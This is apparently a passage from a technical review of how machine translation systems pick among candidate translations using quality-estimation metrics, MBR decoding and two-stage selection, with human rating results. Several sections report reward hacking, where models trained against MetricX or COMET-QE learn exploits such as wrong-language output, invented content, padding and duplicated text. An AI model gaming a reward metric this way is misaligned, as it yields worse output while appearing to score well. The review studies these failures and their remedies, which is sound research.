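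Some of the component scores disagree, which could be a sign of interference. In the preliminary ranking for English to Egyptian Arabic, the 7-billion-parameter system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro eighth. The small system did much better on CometKiwi and MetricX, but one of the judges, GPT-4.1, gave it 75.0 and Gemini 84.5. The judge could also have been wrong or have favoured large language models, and the ranking doesn't show how each system chose its output. Only the human ratings can show which score was misleading.

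Interference could also affect which systems human raters see. With 36 teams, the organisers could not afford to have every system rated, so they used the automatic ranking to pick about 18 per language pair. They took the eight best systems that met limits on size and data, then filled the remaining places from the top of the ranking. A system tuned to the metrics is more likely to be rated, and the automatic rank is the official result for systems left out.

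### Whether current systems have the same problem

Defenders of selection by metric can reply that much of this evidence comes from old metrics or weak translation models. Amrhein and Sennrich acknowledge that they tested only one metric, on one language pair, with a model that was not state of the art. They also sampled without discarding unlikely tokens, which yields more errors. Beam search output from the same models matched the numbers in the source better than any MBR output did. If a stronger model rarely gets numbers wrong, few of its candidate translations will contain number errors for the metric to miss.

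Metrics have also changed. MetricX-24's training data includes artificial bad translations, which should make anything like the hotel review less likely to score well. This may not help much with changed digits, since training on artificial number errors only partly fixed that problem in COMET. None of these experiments tested whether COMET-22, XCOMET or MetricX-24 is sensitive to digits, so it is unknown how large that blind spot is in current metrics.

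The reply is less convincing for metric interference. Pombal and colleagues used COMET-22 and a strong translation model, and reached similar conclusions with a 70-billion-parameter model and 50 candidates. But their evidence is about inflated scores and gives little information about which errors the chosen translations contain.

The selection rule still matters when a metric detects an error weakly or overrates only a few candidates, but wrong numbers that every metric misses need a different kind of check, and a simple program may work better than another learned metric. In Amrhein and Sennrich's study, a script wrongly flagged only about 3% of numbers, mostly because of harmless format changes such as "15:00" for "3 pm". A system could run the same check on its candidates before applying any of the three rules.

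## Which errors a reference-free score rewards, and which of them comparison exposes

The case for MBR decoding assumes that a bad translation with a high QE score will differ noticeably from the other samples. This is true of only some kinds of error, and comparison can also miss errors that a QE metric would detect.

### A metric as a second translation model

The most general argument against relying on QE comes from Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*. Decoding searches for a text y that a translation model scores highly as a translation of x. One could in principle search in the same way for the text that a QE metric scores highest:

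$$y^{*}_{\text{QE}} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \; QE(x, y)$$

Here 𝒴 is the set of all possible texts. The metric is then itself a translation model, and QE reranking approximately decodes from it, choosing only among the N samples in the pool. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that a system can raise its QE score at translation time without improving its translations. They also argue that the metric favours systems similar to its underlying model and penalises translations better than its own best output.

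The clearest example is Prism-src, a metric that scores a candidate by the average log-probability a multilingual translation model assigns to it, so higher is better. One German sentence says that a man isn't ill but has "einen mächtigen Kater", a bad hangover. "Kater" also means "cat". Prism-src gave −0.4 to a translation that says he has "one powerful cat" and −1.6 to the human translation.

They then reranked beam search output from Facebook's WMT 2019 model with COMET-QE. For German–English, the reranked output had a COMET-QE score of 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best system submitted that year. But output optimised for a reference-free metric often scored average or worse on reference-based metrics.

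The pattern was similar in summarization. QuestEval generates questions from both an article and its summary, then checks how many of each text's questions the other answers. Deutsch and colleagues built summaries by repeatedly adding the article sentence that raised QuestEval most. These summaries had the highest QuestEval scores on two datasets, but on one dataset they were among the worst by ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with a human summary. Reranking the output of BART, a summarization model, also gave higher QuestEval scores than any other system.

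These experiments had no human ratings of the optimised output, and reference-based metrics can penalise valid rewording. The comparison was with other submitted systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reranking on one model's translations.

The formal argument is weaker than it looks, because a scorer that always agreed with human raters would also be a function of source and candidate, and its highest-scoring text would be an excellent translation. The argument also applies to MBR decoding. With enough samples, a candidate's average utility settles at a value that depends only on the source, the candidate and the translation model, so it too defines a second model. The important difference between the scores is which bad translations each one rates highly.

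Deutsch and colleagues offer evidence on whether COMET-QE scores a system too high for resembling the translations it would pick itself. They scored each system with COMET-QE, and then by how similar its output was to the translations COMET-QE had picked. Across systems, the two scores correlated at 0.92 on average. But good systems would do well on both measures even if COMET-QE had no such bias. Earlier work by Agrawal and colleagues found no sign that Prism-src ranked a system too high for resembling Prism-src's own output.

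They also found that reference-free metrics often scored human translations below machine output. This was common with Prism-src and QuestEval but less so with COMET-QE, perhaps because its training data included ratings of human translations. Current QE metrics resemble COMET-QE in that they also learn from human ratings. Human translations have also become a less reliable standard. *REBEAL* (2026) reports that the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in WMT's 2022 and 2023 ratings, but that four references from 2024 ranked second, sixth, eighth and ninth.

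### What training on a QE score brings out

Training a translation model to maximise a metric shows more directly which errors the metric rewards. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in rounds in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*. Each round began with ordinary QE reranking. They had the model translate 1,024 sentences eight times each and kept the translation of each sentence that a QE metric scored highest. They then trained the model on those translations.

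Some of the chosen translations were plainly wrong. For a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky, COMET-QE gave a correct English translation 2.84, but gave 5.60 to a version that added an invented list of advice, such as never drinking alone, and 4.58 to a version in German. Such errors were rare at first but could become much more common late in training.

The damage was worst with NLLB-200, a multilingual translation model, in four directions among English, Ukrainian and Czech. Its average BLEURT score fell from 59.4 to 41.4 while the QE score kept rising. Its COMET-22 score, which is computed with human references, also rose, from 71.2 to 73.6. From Czech into Ukrainian, COMET-22 rose from 57.3 to 73.8 while BLEURT fell from 43.4 to 30.1. When He and colleagues read the output, they found many translations in the wrong language. This is also a problem for MBR decoding, because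 COMET-22 is a common utility and failed to penalize the error even with a human reference.

Their remedy was to exclude any translation that a language identifier placed in the wrong language or whose length was unusual relative to the source. With this rule, NLLB-200 reached a BLEURT score of 65.9. Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, didn't need the rule in the same translation directions, since its score rose from 58.6 to 69.6 without it and to 69.5 with it. The same QE metric can therefore badly degrade one model's output without harming another's.

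Newer metrics have similar weaknesses. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning with the reference-free mode of MetricX-24 as the reward. Their examples include an English sentence about USA Gymnastics that the model should have translated into Chinese. MetricX gives a penalty from 0 to 25, and each of these outputs got a low one:

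- 2.36 for a translation into Korean
- 3.08 for a paraphrase in English
- 2.05 for a Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes not having to worry about safety
- 2.91 for a Chinese translation followed by a second copy of itself

The examples give no score for a correct translation of the sentence, so they show that MetricX barely penalised these errors, not that it scored them above a correct translation.

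Repeating the translation exploits the design of MetricX. When MetricX scores with a reference, the reference follows the translation in the input. Liu and colleagues suggest that a second copy of the translation is therefore read as a perfectly matching reference. In a preliminary experiment, a model with 0.5 billion parameters ended up repeating the translation in all of its outputs. Models with 8 billion parameters didn't.

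The main experiment used LLaMAX3, an 8-billion-parameter language model that supports about 100 languages, and evaluated it in 1,414 language directions. The table shows the results as two corrections were added to the reward. spBLEU is a version of BLEU suited to many languages. In the xCOMET column, any output in the wrong language gets the lowest possible score.

| Reward in training | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
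|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 83.0 | 17.3 | 67.6 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40.0 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and a language check | 4.0% | 79.1 | 13.0 | 71.9 |
| MetricX, a language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65.2 | 19.5 | 71.3 |
| Human references, for comparison | 0% | 62.0 | – | – |

With MetricX alone, nearly all the output was in the wrong language and much too short. A language check fixed the first problem but left translations longer than the references, and spBLEU stayed below that of the starting model. To correct the length, Liu and colleagues matched words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. If the source has m words, the translation has n and the method finds k matches, then precision is k/n, recall is k/m, and F₁ is their harmonic mean. The full reward is

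$$r(x, y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language} \\ -\text{MetricX}(x, y) + 20 \cdot F_1(x, y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Before computing F₁, the method also masks words that the model left in another language. Suppose a source has ten words and the method matches nine of them. A ten-word translation has an F₁ of 0.90, while a version padded to 15 words has 0.72. The padding lowers the reward by 3.6 points, more than any of the MetricX penalties in the examples above.

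xCOMET scored the longer translations slightly higher than the better-proportioned ones, 71.9 to 71.3, although it was comparing them with human references. Some of that difference may be real quality, but it suggests that comparison is a weak defence against padding when the utility is a learned metric.

In both studies, human raters judged the output of the model trained with the corrections to be as good as or better than the starting model's in most cases. Neither study asked raters to compare the output of models trained with and without the corrections.

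### How much further training searches than selection

Training searches far more widely than choosing among N samples does, so these experiments show which exploits can score well on a QE metric but give little evidence of how often reranking encounters them. In the earlier example, 1% of samples were exploits that always scored highest, and choosing from eight samples raised their share of the output to 8%. If the model then learned to reproduce the selected outputs exactly, their share would reach 47% after a second round of selection and 99% after a third.

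Under this assumption, three rounds of choosing from eight samples are equivalent to one choice from 512, and ten rounds to one choice from about a billion. An error that the model makes once in a billion samples before the first round would appear in about two thirds of its output after ten. A pool of 1,024 samples from the original model would contain that error for only about one source sentence in a million. Real models copy their training examples much less exactly, so errors spread more slowly, but repeated rounds can still pick up far rarer errors than a single choice can.

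Some errors are common even without reinforcement learning. Before any such training, 7.7% of LLaMAX3's output was in the wrong language. At that rate, a pool of 32 independent samples would contain at least one such translation 92% of the time. In practice, the errors will be concentrated in certain languages, so the risk is near zero for some language pairs and above 92% for others. Liu and colleagues also trained on directions that the model translated poorly, so their results are a poor guide to English–German.

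### The same candidates with and without comparison

*In the Blind* comes closest to directly testing whether comparison exposes such errors. Its pool had up to 26 candidates for each of 3,277 documents, from seven models under several prompts. One selector used QE reranking, taking the candidate with the best average rank under MetricX-24 and CometKiwi. A second used two-stage selection. It kept the three best-ranked candidates, scored each against the other two with a reference-based COMET model, and took the one with the highest score.

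A language identifier flagged 154 of the documents chosen by QE reranking as being in the wrong language, and 87 of those chosen by two-stage selection. Excluding false alarms, where the identifier mistook Indonesian for Malay, the counts are 145 and 74, so the second stage removed about half the errors.

| Target language (198 documents each) | Wrong language, QE reranking | Wrong language, two-stage selection |
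|---|---|---|
| Kazakh | 54 | 36 |
| Belarusian | 63 | 29 |
| Armenian | 14 | 1 |

Most of the wrong Kazakh and Armenian translations were in Russian, and most of the wrong Belarusian ones were in Ukrainian. According to the paper, the remaining errors occur because several candidates in the same wrong language raise one another's scores. In a shortlist of three, two such candidates are enough. If similarity is 0.9 within a language and 0.4 across languages, as in the earlier two-group example, two Russian candidates average 0.65 each and a lone Kazakh one averages 0.40. With one Russian candidate and two Kazakh ones, the scores are reversed and a Kazakh translation wins.

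This assumes that COMET scores a Kazakh translation lower against a Russian one than against another in Kazakh. He and colleagues' results suggest that the difference may be small, because COMET models can detect that two texts in different languages have the same meaning. A utility that compares words or characters, such as BLEU or chrF, should separate most pairs of languages more clearly. *In the Blind* didn't test such a utility for this purpose, nor did it run MBR decoding on the whole pool, where more candidates might have been in the right language.

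Comparison can also conceal an error. *ACES* (2022) is a collection of tests in which a metric must score a correct translation above an incorrect one. Reference-based metrics did worst when the incorrect translation shared most of its words with the reference and the correct one used different words. On these tests, their average correlation with the right answers was 0.05, where 0 is no better than chance, compared with 0.23 for reference-free metrics. In tests with invented content, replacing a word in the correct translation with a synonym of the reference's word lowered the correlation of reference-based metrics by 0.22 and hardly affected that of reference-free metrics.

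The same thing could happen in MBR decoding when a candidate copies the pool's usual wording but gets one word wrong. Averaging over many pseudo-references should help if their wording varies, because a correct synonym will then match some of them. The two groups in *ACES* contain different metrics, so the gap may not come entirely from the reference. Also, 0.23 is still a poor result.

A better control is to use the same scorer with and without a human reference. *Lost in the Source Language* (2024) did this with two language models rating Chinese–English translations. On 343 source sentences with poor references, having a reference helped much less, and sometimes the language model did better with only the source. These references were flawed human translations, but poor pseudo-references should do similar harm.

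Good references from professional translators would only partly solve the problem. *REBEAL* found unsupported additions in every set of WMT references it checked, and text copied from the source in seven of nine sets.

### Errors by selection rule

The next table applies this evidence to six kinds of error. "Measured" means a study counted or observed the error among the translations the rule chose. "Inferred" marks an entry based on metric scores, training experiments or the two-group example.

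| Error | QE reranking | MBR decoding | Two-stage selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | Measured: chosen in 145 of 3,277 documents, because QE metrics barely penalise it | Inferred: rejected if few samples share it and the utility reacts to the language | Measured: chosen in 74 of the same documents, with a shortlist of three |
| Copied source | Inferred: often chosen, since MetricX gave a low penalty to a paraphrase in the source language | Inferred: rejected unless common, since COMET scored copies far lower against other samples | Inferred: rejected if only one copy passes the filter, chosen if copies fill the shortlist |
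| Omission or padding | Inferred: often chosen, since QE metrics gave high scores to padded text and rewarded short output in training | Measured for omissions: 7 major ones with BLEURT, against 18 for beam search. Inferred for padding: short additions survive, as they cost little similarity | Inferred: large changes are rejected if the rest of the shortlist is complete, while short additions survive |
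| Fluent unrelated text | Measured: early versions of COMET-QE chose some | Inferred: rejected, because it resembles no other sample, unless the metric overrates it against any reference | Inferred: rejected in the second stage unless both metrics overrate it |
| Changed number or name | Inferred: survives about as often as it occurs, if the metric ignores it | Measured: 7.2% and 16.6% of numbers wrong with two versions of COMET | Inferred: survives unless one of the two metrics reacts to it |
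| Error shared by most samples | Inferred: avoided if the metric detects it and the pool contains a correct translation | Inferred: chosen, because the samples support one another | Inferred: avoided if the filter removes most of the flawed samples |

Comparing samples outperforms QE reranking most clearly on unrelated text, which resembles no other sample, and least on changed numbers, which barely affect similarity. QE reranking works better when most samples share an error that its metric can detect.

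The Kazakh results may be a case where a QE filter did harm, since a filter that favours Russian can give Russian outputs two of the three places on the shortlist even when they are a minority of the pool. A larger shortlist would probably have helped, though no experiment has tested this.

Only the first row compares two rules on the same candidates. The other measured entries come from different models, metrics and languages, so the counts in different columns aren't comparable.

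### Checks outside the metric

Wrong-language output is easier to detect with a language identifier than with any of the three rules. *In the Blind* converts each candidate's MetricX score to a standard score within its pool, so that higher is better, and subtracts three times the identifier's confidence if the language is wrong. In one case, a telephone scene from an old film was to be translated into Kazakh. A Russian candidate had a MetricX penalty of 1.65 and the best Kazakh candidate had 2.58, which gave standard scores of 0.82 and 0.71. The identifier labelled the first candidate Russian with a confidence of 1, which lowered its score to −2.18, so the Kazakh candidate was chosen. MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET had all scored the Russian candidate higher, so no weighting of these three metrics would have chosen the Kazakh one.

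With this penalty, the number of chosen documents that the identifier flagged fell from 162 to zero. The zero is partly guaranteed, because the same identifier imposed the penalty and counted the errors. The penalty also counts against correct Indonesian translations that the identifier mislabels as Malay.

Length checks and word alignment can catch large omissions and additions. These checks are least reliable for languages with little data, where wrong-language output is most common. He et al. also acknowledge that an invented statement of ordinary length in the right language would pass both their length check and their language check.

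## What human raters found when the rules were compared

Each selection rule raises scores on the metric it uses, and often on related metrics, so only human ratings can show which rule gives the best translations. In two studies, people rated the output of QE reranking, MBR decoding and two-stage selection on the same source sentences. The 2022 study used conventional translation models, and the 2024 study used a large language model. On average, two-stage selection ranked first and QE reranking last in both. The studies' results differ on whether these rules improve on ordinary decoding at all.

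### Ratings of conventional translation models

Fernandes and colleagues tested models of two sizes. The larger models, which had won WMT's 2019 news task from English into German and Russian, were trained on more than 20 million sentence pairs. The smaller models translated English into German and French and were trained on a little over 200,000 sentence pairs from talks. QE reranking used COMET-QE, MBR decoding used the 2020 version of COMET, and the baseline was beam search.

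For each of the four test sets, professional translators rated 300 sentences of at most 30 words on the five-point scale. They saw the different translations of a sentence side by side, in random order and without duplicates. An asterisk in the table marks a significant improvement over beam search. The tuned reranker, which combines four QE metrics with the model's log-probability, also served as the filter in two-stage selection.

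| Output | English–German, news | English–Russian, news | English–German, talks | English–French, talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 4.51 | 4.07 | 4.38 | 4.00 |
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| QE reranking (COMET-QE alone) | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| MBR decoding (COMET) | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79* | 4.05* |
| Two-stage selection | 4.30 | 3.72* | 3.83* | 4.09* |
| Tuned reranker alone | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90* | 4.05* |

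Raters scored QE reranking lowest on all four test sets, although COMET and BLEURT both scored its output above beam search every time. BLEU fell on all four, in line with the ratings, but it isn't a reliable warning because it also fell for the tuned reranker on both news sets, where raters scored the output slightly above beam search.

The researchers then had professional translators and linguists mark errors in the news translations under MQM. The MQM scores here measure quality, so higher is better. Each cell below gives the numbers of major and critical errors, followed by the score.

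| Output | English–German | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 67 / 0 / 97.04 | 11 / 0 / 99.30 |
| Beam search | 139 / 0 / 95.66 | 239 / 49 / 79.78 |
| QE reranking (COMET-QE alone) | 204 / 0 / 93.47 | 254 / 80 / 76.25 |
| MBR decoding (COMET) | 161 / 0 / 94.38 | 182 / 40 / 83.65 |
| Two-stage selection | 138 / 0 / 95.44 | 134 / 45 / 86.78* |
| Tuned reranker alone | 109 / 0 / 96.20 | 141 / 45 / 85.97* |

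In Russian, QE reranking raised critical errors from beam search's 49 to 80, and MBR decoding lowered them to 40. The weighted error total was 22% higher than beam search for QE reranking, 23% lower for MBR decoding and 34% lower for two-stage selection. MBR decoding's improvement wasn't significant. Two-stage selection did better than MBR decoding because it made fewer major errors, though it made five more critical ones.

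The German results are much less favourable. QE reranking and MBR decoding both scored below beam search. The text of *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* ranks two-stage selection among the two best systems in both languages, but beam search scored slightly higher in German. The two are effectively tied, with weighted error totals of 703 for beam search and 700 for two-stage selection.

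The kinds of error also changed. In German, the tuned reranker and two-stage selection made far fewer register errors, such as an informal pronoun where the text needs a formal one, but more word-choice errors. In Russian, they made about half as many word-choice errors as beam search.

### How much of the gain came from the filter

The tuned reranker did about as well without a second stage, so these scores don't show that filtering by QE and then choosing by agreement works best. Adding MBR decoding to the reranker lowered the German MQM score by 0.76 and raised the Russian one by 0.81. On the five-point scale, the second stage also helped on two test sets and hurt on the other two, by at most 0.07 points either way.

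The study offers stronger evidence for combining QE metrics. The tuned reranker scored 2.73 points higher than the COMET-QE reranker in German and 9.72 higher in Russian. Both chose from up to 200 candidates, so pool size doesn't explain the difference. These gaps are larger than those between MBR decoding and COMET-QE reranking, which were 0.91 and 7.40.

One reason may be that a translation that COMET-QE overrates can be chosen only if it also scores well on the other three metrics or has a high probability under the translation model. Odd translations often have a low probability, so the log-probability term may provide some of the protection that MBR decoding gets from comparing samples. Fernandes and colleagues didn't test the tuned reranker without this term, so its contribution is unknown.

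The comparison between MBR decoding and QE reranking is also uneven, because MBR decoding had only 50 candidates. We can't tell whether COMET-QE would have done better or worse with 50.

### Ratings of a language model's translations

Kovacs and colleagues ran a larger test with Gemini 1.0 Pro, which generated 128 samples for each source text. For each of six language pairs, raters marked errors in translations of 400 segments, each a sentence or short passage. The German and Chinese segments came from WMT 2023, and raters saw them in the context of the whole document. The others came from FLORES-200, a multilingual test set, and raters saw them one at a time, without context. MQM is a penalty here, so lower is better.

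The main comparison of the three rules used metrics from one family, MetricX-QE for quality estimation and MetricX for the utility. Two-stage selection kept 32 candidates. An asterisk marks a significant difference from greedy decoding, in either direction.

| Language pair | Greedy decoding | QE reranking | MBR decoding | Two-stage selection | Two-stage selection with several utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
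| English–German | 2.22 | 2.32 | 2.38 | 2.13 | 1.69* |
| Chinese–English | 2.56 | 3.05 | 3.15* | 2.81 | 2.55 |
| English–Swahili | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| English–Hausa | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| English–Hindi | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.70* |
| English–Malayalam | 1.74 | 2.60* | 1.70 | 1.84 | 1.39* |
| All six | 1.52 | 1.77* | 1.59 | 1.53 | 1.27* |

The bottom row is slightly lower than the plain average of the rows above it, perhaps because the language pairs had different numbers of rated segments.

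With MetricX alone, even the best rule only matched greedy decoding, which needs no extra samples and no metric. Two-stage selection beat both of its components in German, Chinese and Hausa, and fell between them in the other three languages. It was never significantly better or worse than greedy decoding.

Other metrics didn't change the picture much. The raters also scored XCOMET, CometKiwi and COMET-22 on the German and Chinese segments, and versions of COMET adapted to African or Indian languages on the rest. Counting every single metric and language pair, MBR decoding had a lower penalty than greedy decoding in five of 14 cases and QE reranking in one of ten. None of those six improvements was significant, but six of the other results were significantly worse:

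- MBR decoding with MetricX and with XCOMET, for Chinese–English
- MBR decoding with IndicCOMET, for Malayalam
- QE reranking with MetricX-QE, for Malayalam
- QE reranking with CometKiwi, for German
- QE reranking with AfriCOMET-QE, for Swahili

If selection made no difference, 24 tests at the 5% level would produce about 0.6 significant losses on average, so chance is unlikely to explain all six.

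Choosing the candidate with the best average rank across ten or more metrics helped in all six language pairs and cut the overall penalty to 1.27, significantly below that of greedy decoding. Filtering by QE and then choosing by a mix of at least four reference-based metrics also scored 1.27, so the filter saved computation but didn't improve quality further.

### How firm the order of the rules is

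Kovacs and colleagues tested each rule against greedy decoding but not against the other rules. Their significance levels give a rough idea of the noise. QE reranking was 0.25 points worse than greedy decoding overall, with a p-value between 0.001 and 0.01, which implies a standard error of about 0.08 to 0.10 for that difference.

If the other differences are about as noisy, MBR decoding's lead of 0.18 over QE reranking is around two standard errors, and two-stage selection's lead of 0.06 over MBR decoding is less than one. The first lead is probably real for this set of languages, but the second could easily be chance.

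MBR decoding's overall lead also depends on two languages, Hindi and Malayalam, where MBR decoding with MetricX had a lower penalty than QE reranking with MetricX-QE by 0.39 and 0.90 points. QE reranking had a slightly lower penalty in German, Chinese, Swahili and Hausa, by 0.03 to 0.13 points.

Related metrics from the COMET family show a similar imbalance:

| Language pair | Metrics | QE reranking | MBR decoding |
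|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | CometKiwi, XCOMET | 2.96 | 2.74 |
| Chinese–English | CometKiwi, XCOMET | 2.98 | 3.04 |
| English–Swahili | AfriCOMET-QE, AfriCOMET | 1.44 | 0.97 |
| English–Hausa | AfriCOMET-QE, AfriCOMET | 1.29 | 1.17 |

QE reranking and MBR decoding each won five of the ten matched comparisons. But QE reranking never led by more than 0.13, whereas MBR decoding's leads ranged from 0.12 to 0.90. One would expect this if the two rules usually do about equally well but comparison with other samples occasionally prevents serious failures. Ten comparisons on overlapping segments are too few to confirm that explanation.

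The ratings are also noisy, because only one person rated each translation. But the same person rated every translation of a given segment, so a strict rater penalised all the systems alike. Having one rater isn't unusual. According to *REBEAL*, WMT's 2022 MQM ratings also had one rater per segment for English–German and English–Russian, though three for English–Chinese.

### Better style at the cost of accuracy

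The breakdown by error type shows where selection by MetricX went wrong. "Other" covers style, terminology and local conventions.

| Output, all six language pairs | Fluency | Accuracy | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 1.52 |
| QE reranking (MetricX-QE) | 0.33 | 1.06 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| MBR decoding (MetricX) | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 1.59 |
| Two-stage selection | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.53 |
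| Two-stage selection with several utilities | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 1.27 |
| Human translation | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 1.80 |

MBR decoding lowered the penalty for "other" errors by 0.13 but raised the penalty for accuracy errors by 0.18. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that metrics give higher scores to fluent, well-styled translations, and that selecting by metrics used to help because earlier translation models wrote awkwardly. Modern language models already write fluent translations, so selection improves them less, and the loss of accuracy outweighs the improvement.

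Their evidence for this is stronger for accuracy and style than for fluency. Fluency clearly improved in Chinese–English, where the penalty fell from 0.42 to 0.28 with MBR decoding and to 0.24 with QE reranking. In German, MBR decoding with MetricX was slightly less fluent than greedy decoding, and QE reranking with CometKiwi was much less fluent (0.75 against 0.46). The overall fluency penalty hardly changed under MBR decoding and rose under QE reranking.

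Their example of the seller whose item hasn't shipped yet shows how this happens in one segment. The last column gives the MetricX penalty for each chosen translation when compared with a human translation.

| Rule and metric | Status of the item in the translation | Accuracy points deducted | Fluency points deducted | MetricX penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Not yet shipped | 0 | 1 | 0.659 |
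| QE reranking, MetricX-QE | Not yet shipped | 0 | 0 | 0.438 |
| QE reranking, CometKiwi | Not ready yet | 0 | 0 | 0.264 |
| MBR decoding, MetricX or XCOMET | Not in stock | 10 | 1 | 0.259 |
| MBR decoding, COMET-22 | Not yet shipped | 0 | 1 | 0.981 |
| Two-stage selection, MetricX-QE then MetricX | Not yet ready | 5 | 0 | 0.432 |

Both versions of QE reranking chose a translation with no marked errors, whereas MBR decoding with MetricX chose the worst one in the table. CometKiwi gave the out-of-stock version a lower score, 0.70, than the 0.87 it gave its own choice. The mistake barely affected the MetricX-QE penalty, which was 0.94, close to the 0.88 for the greedy translation and below the 1.06 for the translation that COMET-22 chose.

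Kovacs and colleagues attribute such errors partly to pseudo-references that share the mistranslation and a metric that doesn't use the source text, but these can't fully explain this case. MetricX still gave the out-of-stock version the lowest penalty with a human translation as the reference. XCOMET, which can take the source as input, also scored it best.

Bad pseudo-references also can't explain the loss of accuracy under QE reranking, which doesn't use them and had an even higher accuracy penalty than MBR decoding. A more likely cause for both methods is that these metrics give too little weight to accuracy errors relative to style.

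The example also shows how uncertain a single rating is. The translations chosen by CometKiwi and by two-stage selection are almost the same, except that the first has "not ready yet" where the second has "not yet ready". The rater deducted nothing for the first and five points for the second. One such inconsistency changes an average over 400 segments by only 0.0125 points, and random slips largely cancel out, though a rater's consistent preferences wouldn't.

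### Automatic scores for matched pairs of metrics

Human ratings cover six language pairs, but Kovacs and colleagues also computed automatic scores for 14. These scores allow a broader comparison of MBR decoding with QE reranking, as long as the evaluation metric comes from a different family than the metric used to select translations. Even then, they can only suggest which rule does better, because the families may share biases.

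MBR decoding with MetricX beat QE reranking with MetricX-QE on 11 of the 12 metrics outside the MetricX family. For example, it scored 85.5 against 84.4 on XCOMET and 50.3 against 49.3 on chrF. The exception was TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference.

MBR decoding with COMET-22 also beat QE reranking with CometKiwi-22, the QE metric from the same year, on all eight metrics outside the COMET family. Results were mixed for the next generation of metrics. MBR decoding with XCOMET scored higher than QE reranking with the 2023 version of CometKiwi on MetricX, but lower on BLEURT and the overlap metrics.

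These scores help rank the two rules but are misleading about whether to use either. Greedy decoding scored 82.3 on XCOMET, below both MetricX rules, and it also scored below them on CometKiwi. Human raters, however, found greedy decoding slightly better than MBR decoding and significantly better than QE reranking. Overlap metrics instead underrated translations chosen with a mix of metrics. The two-stage system with several utilities scored 55.1 on chrF, below the 57.2 for greedy decoding, but raters preferred its translations.

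### Which score tracks the raters more closely

In a second analysis, Kovacs and colleagues measured how well each score agreed with the human ratings. For every rated translation, they computed the QE score and the average utility over the 128 pseudo-references. They compared each score with the ratings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when two scores put translations in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

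| Language pair | MetricX with pseudo-references | MetricX-QE | COMET-22 with pseudo-references | CometKiwi-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 0.289 | 0.291 | 0.290 | 0.274 |
| English–German | 0.089 | 0.046 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| English–Hausa | 0.111 | 0.093 | 0.067 | 0.032 |
| English–Swahili | 0.211 | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.173 |
| English–Hindi | 0.097 | 0.065 | 0.088 | 0.087 |
| English–Malayalam | 0.149 | 0.130 | 0.159 | 0.179 |

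The pseudo-reference score agreed better with the raters in five of six language pairs for MetricX and five of six for COMET-22. XCOMET beat the 2023 version of CometKiwi in all six pairs with the largest models and in five with the next largest. With Pearson's correlation, which also accounts for the size of the differences, the count stayed at five for MetricX but fell to four for COMET-22.

With both MetricX and COMET-22, scores averaged over 128 of Gemini's own samples, used as pseudo-references, agreed better with raters than scores against the single human reference in five of six pairs. This may partly be because the human translations in this study were not especially good. Still, the result makes it unlikely that poor pseudo-references are the main cause of MBR decoding's failures.

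All of these correlations come from a biased sample. Raters saw at most 15 translations per segment, and most of those had been selected from the pool of 128 by one of the rules. A translation selected by MetricX-QE always has a very good MetricX-QE score, and some of these translations are exploits. Including them lowers the metric's correlation with the raters. A metric that selected none of the rated translations is not affected this way.

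The sample includes translations chosen by MetricX and by MetricX-QE in every language pair, so neither has an obvious advantage. The bias should favour CometKiwi-22 over COMET-22, because raters scored COMET-22's choices in German and Chinese but never scored translations chosen by CometKiwi-22 alone. Even so, COMET-22 had the higher correlation in both languages. The bias may also explain why the smaller XCOMET model, which also chose no rated translations by itself, often had the highest correlation of any single metric.

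Correlation with raters was a poor guide to which rule would choose better translations, since selection depends only on the few translations at the top. In German, Swahili and Hausa, MetricX with pseudo-references agreed better with raters across the rated translations, but QE reranking chose slightly better ones. The rule whose score had the higher Kendall correlation chose better translations in only three of six language pairs, no better than chance.

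### Why the two studies differ

Fernandes and colleagues found that MBR decoding usually matched or beat the baseline, which agrees with the ratings that Freitag, Grangier and colleagues had collected for BLEURT. Kovacs and colleagues found that it usually didn't. They think this is mainly because translation models have improved, which leaves less for selection to correct.

As evidence, the paper reports that greedy decoding beat the human translation in every language pair, but its results show this for only five of the six. In Chinese–English, the human translation had the lower penalty, 2.42 against 2.56 for greedy decoding. The difference between greedy decoding and human translation was significant only in Hindi and overall. Human translations also vary in quality, so beating them doesn't establish that greedy output is excellent.

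The 2022 study partly supports this explanation. In the MQM ratings, Russian beam search output was almost 20 points below the human translation, and MBR decoding gained nearly four points. German beam search output was only 1.4 points below the human translation, and both single-metric rules made it worse, which resembles the newer study's result. The French talks don't fit the explanation, because MBR decoding improved the output significantly even though beam search was only 0.08 points below the human translation on the five-point scale.

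Baseline quality alone doesn't explain the differences between languages in the 2024 study either. MBR decoding with MetricX did the most harm in Chinese–English, where greedy decoding had the highest penalty, and the most good in Hindi, where greedy decoding had the lowest. Penalties aren't strictly comparable between languages, though, because the texts and probably the raters differ.

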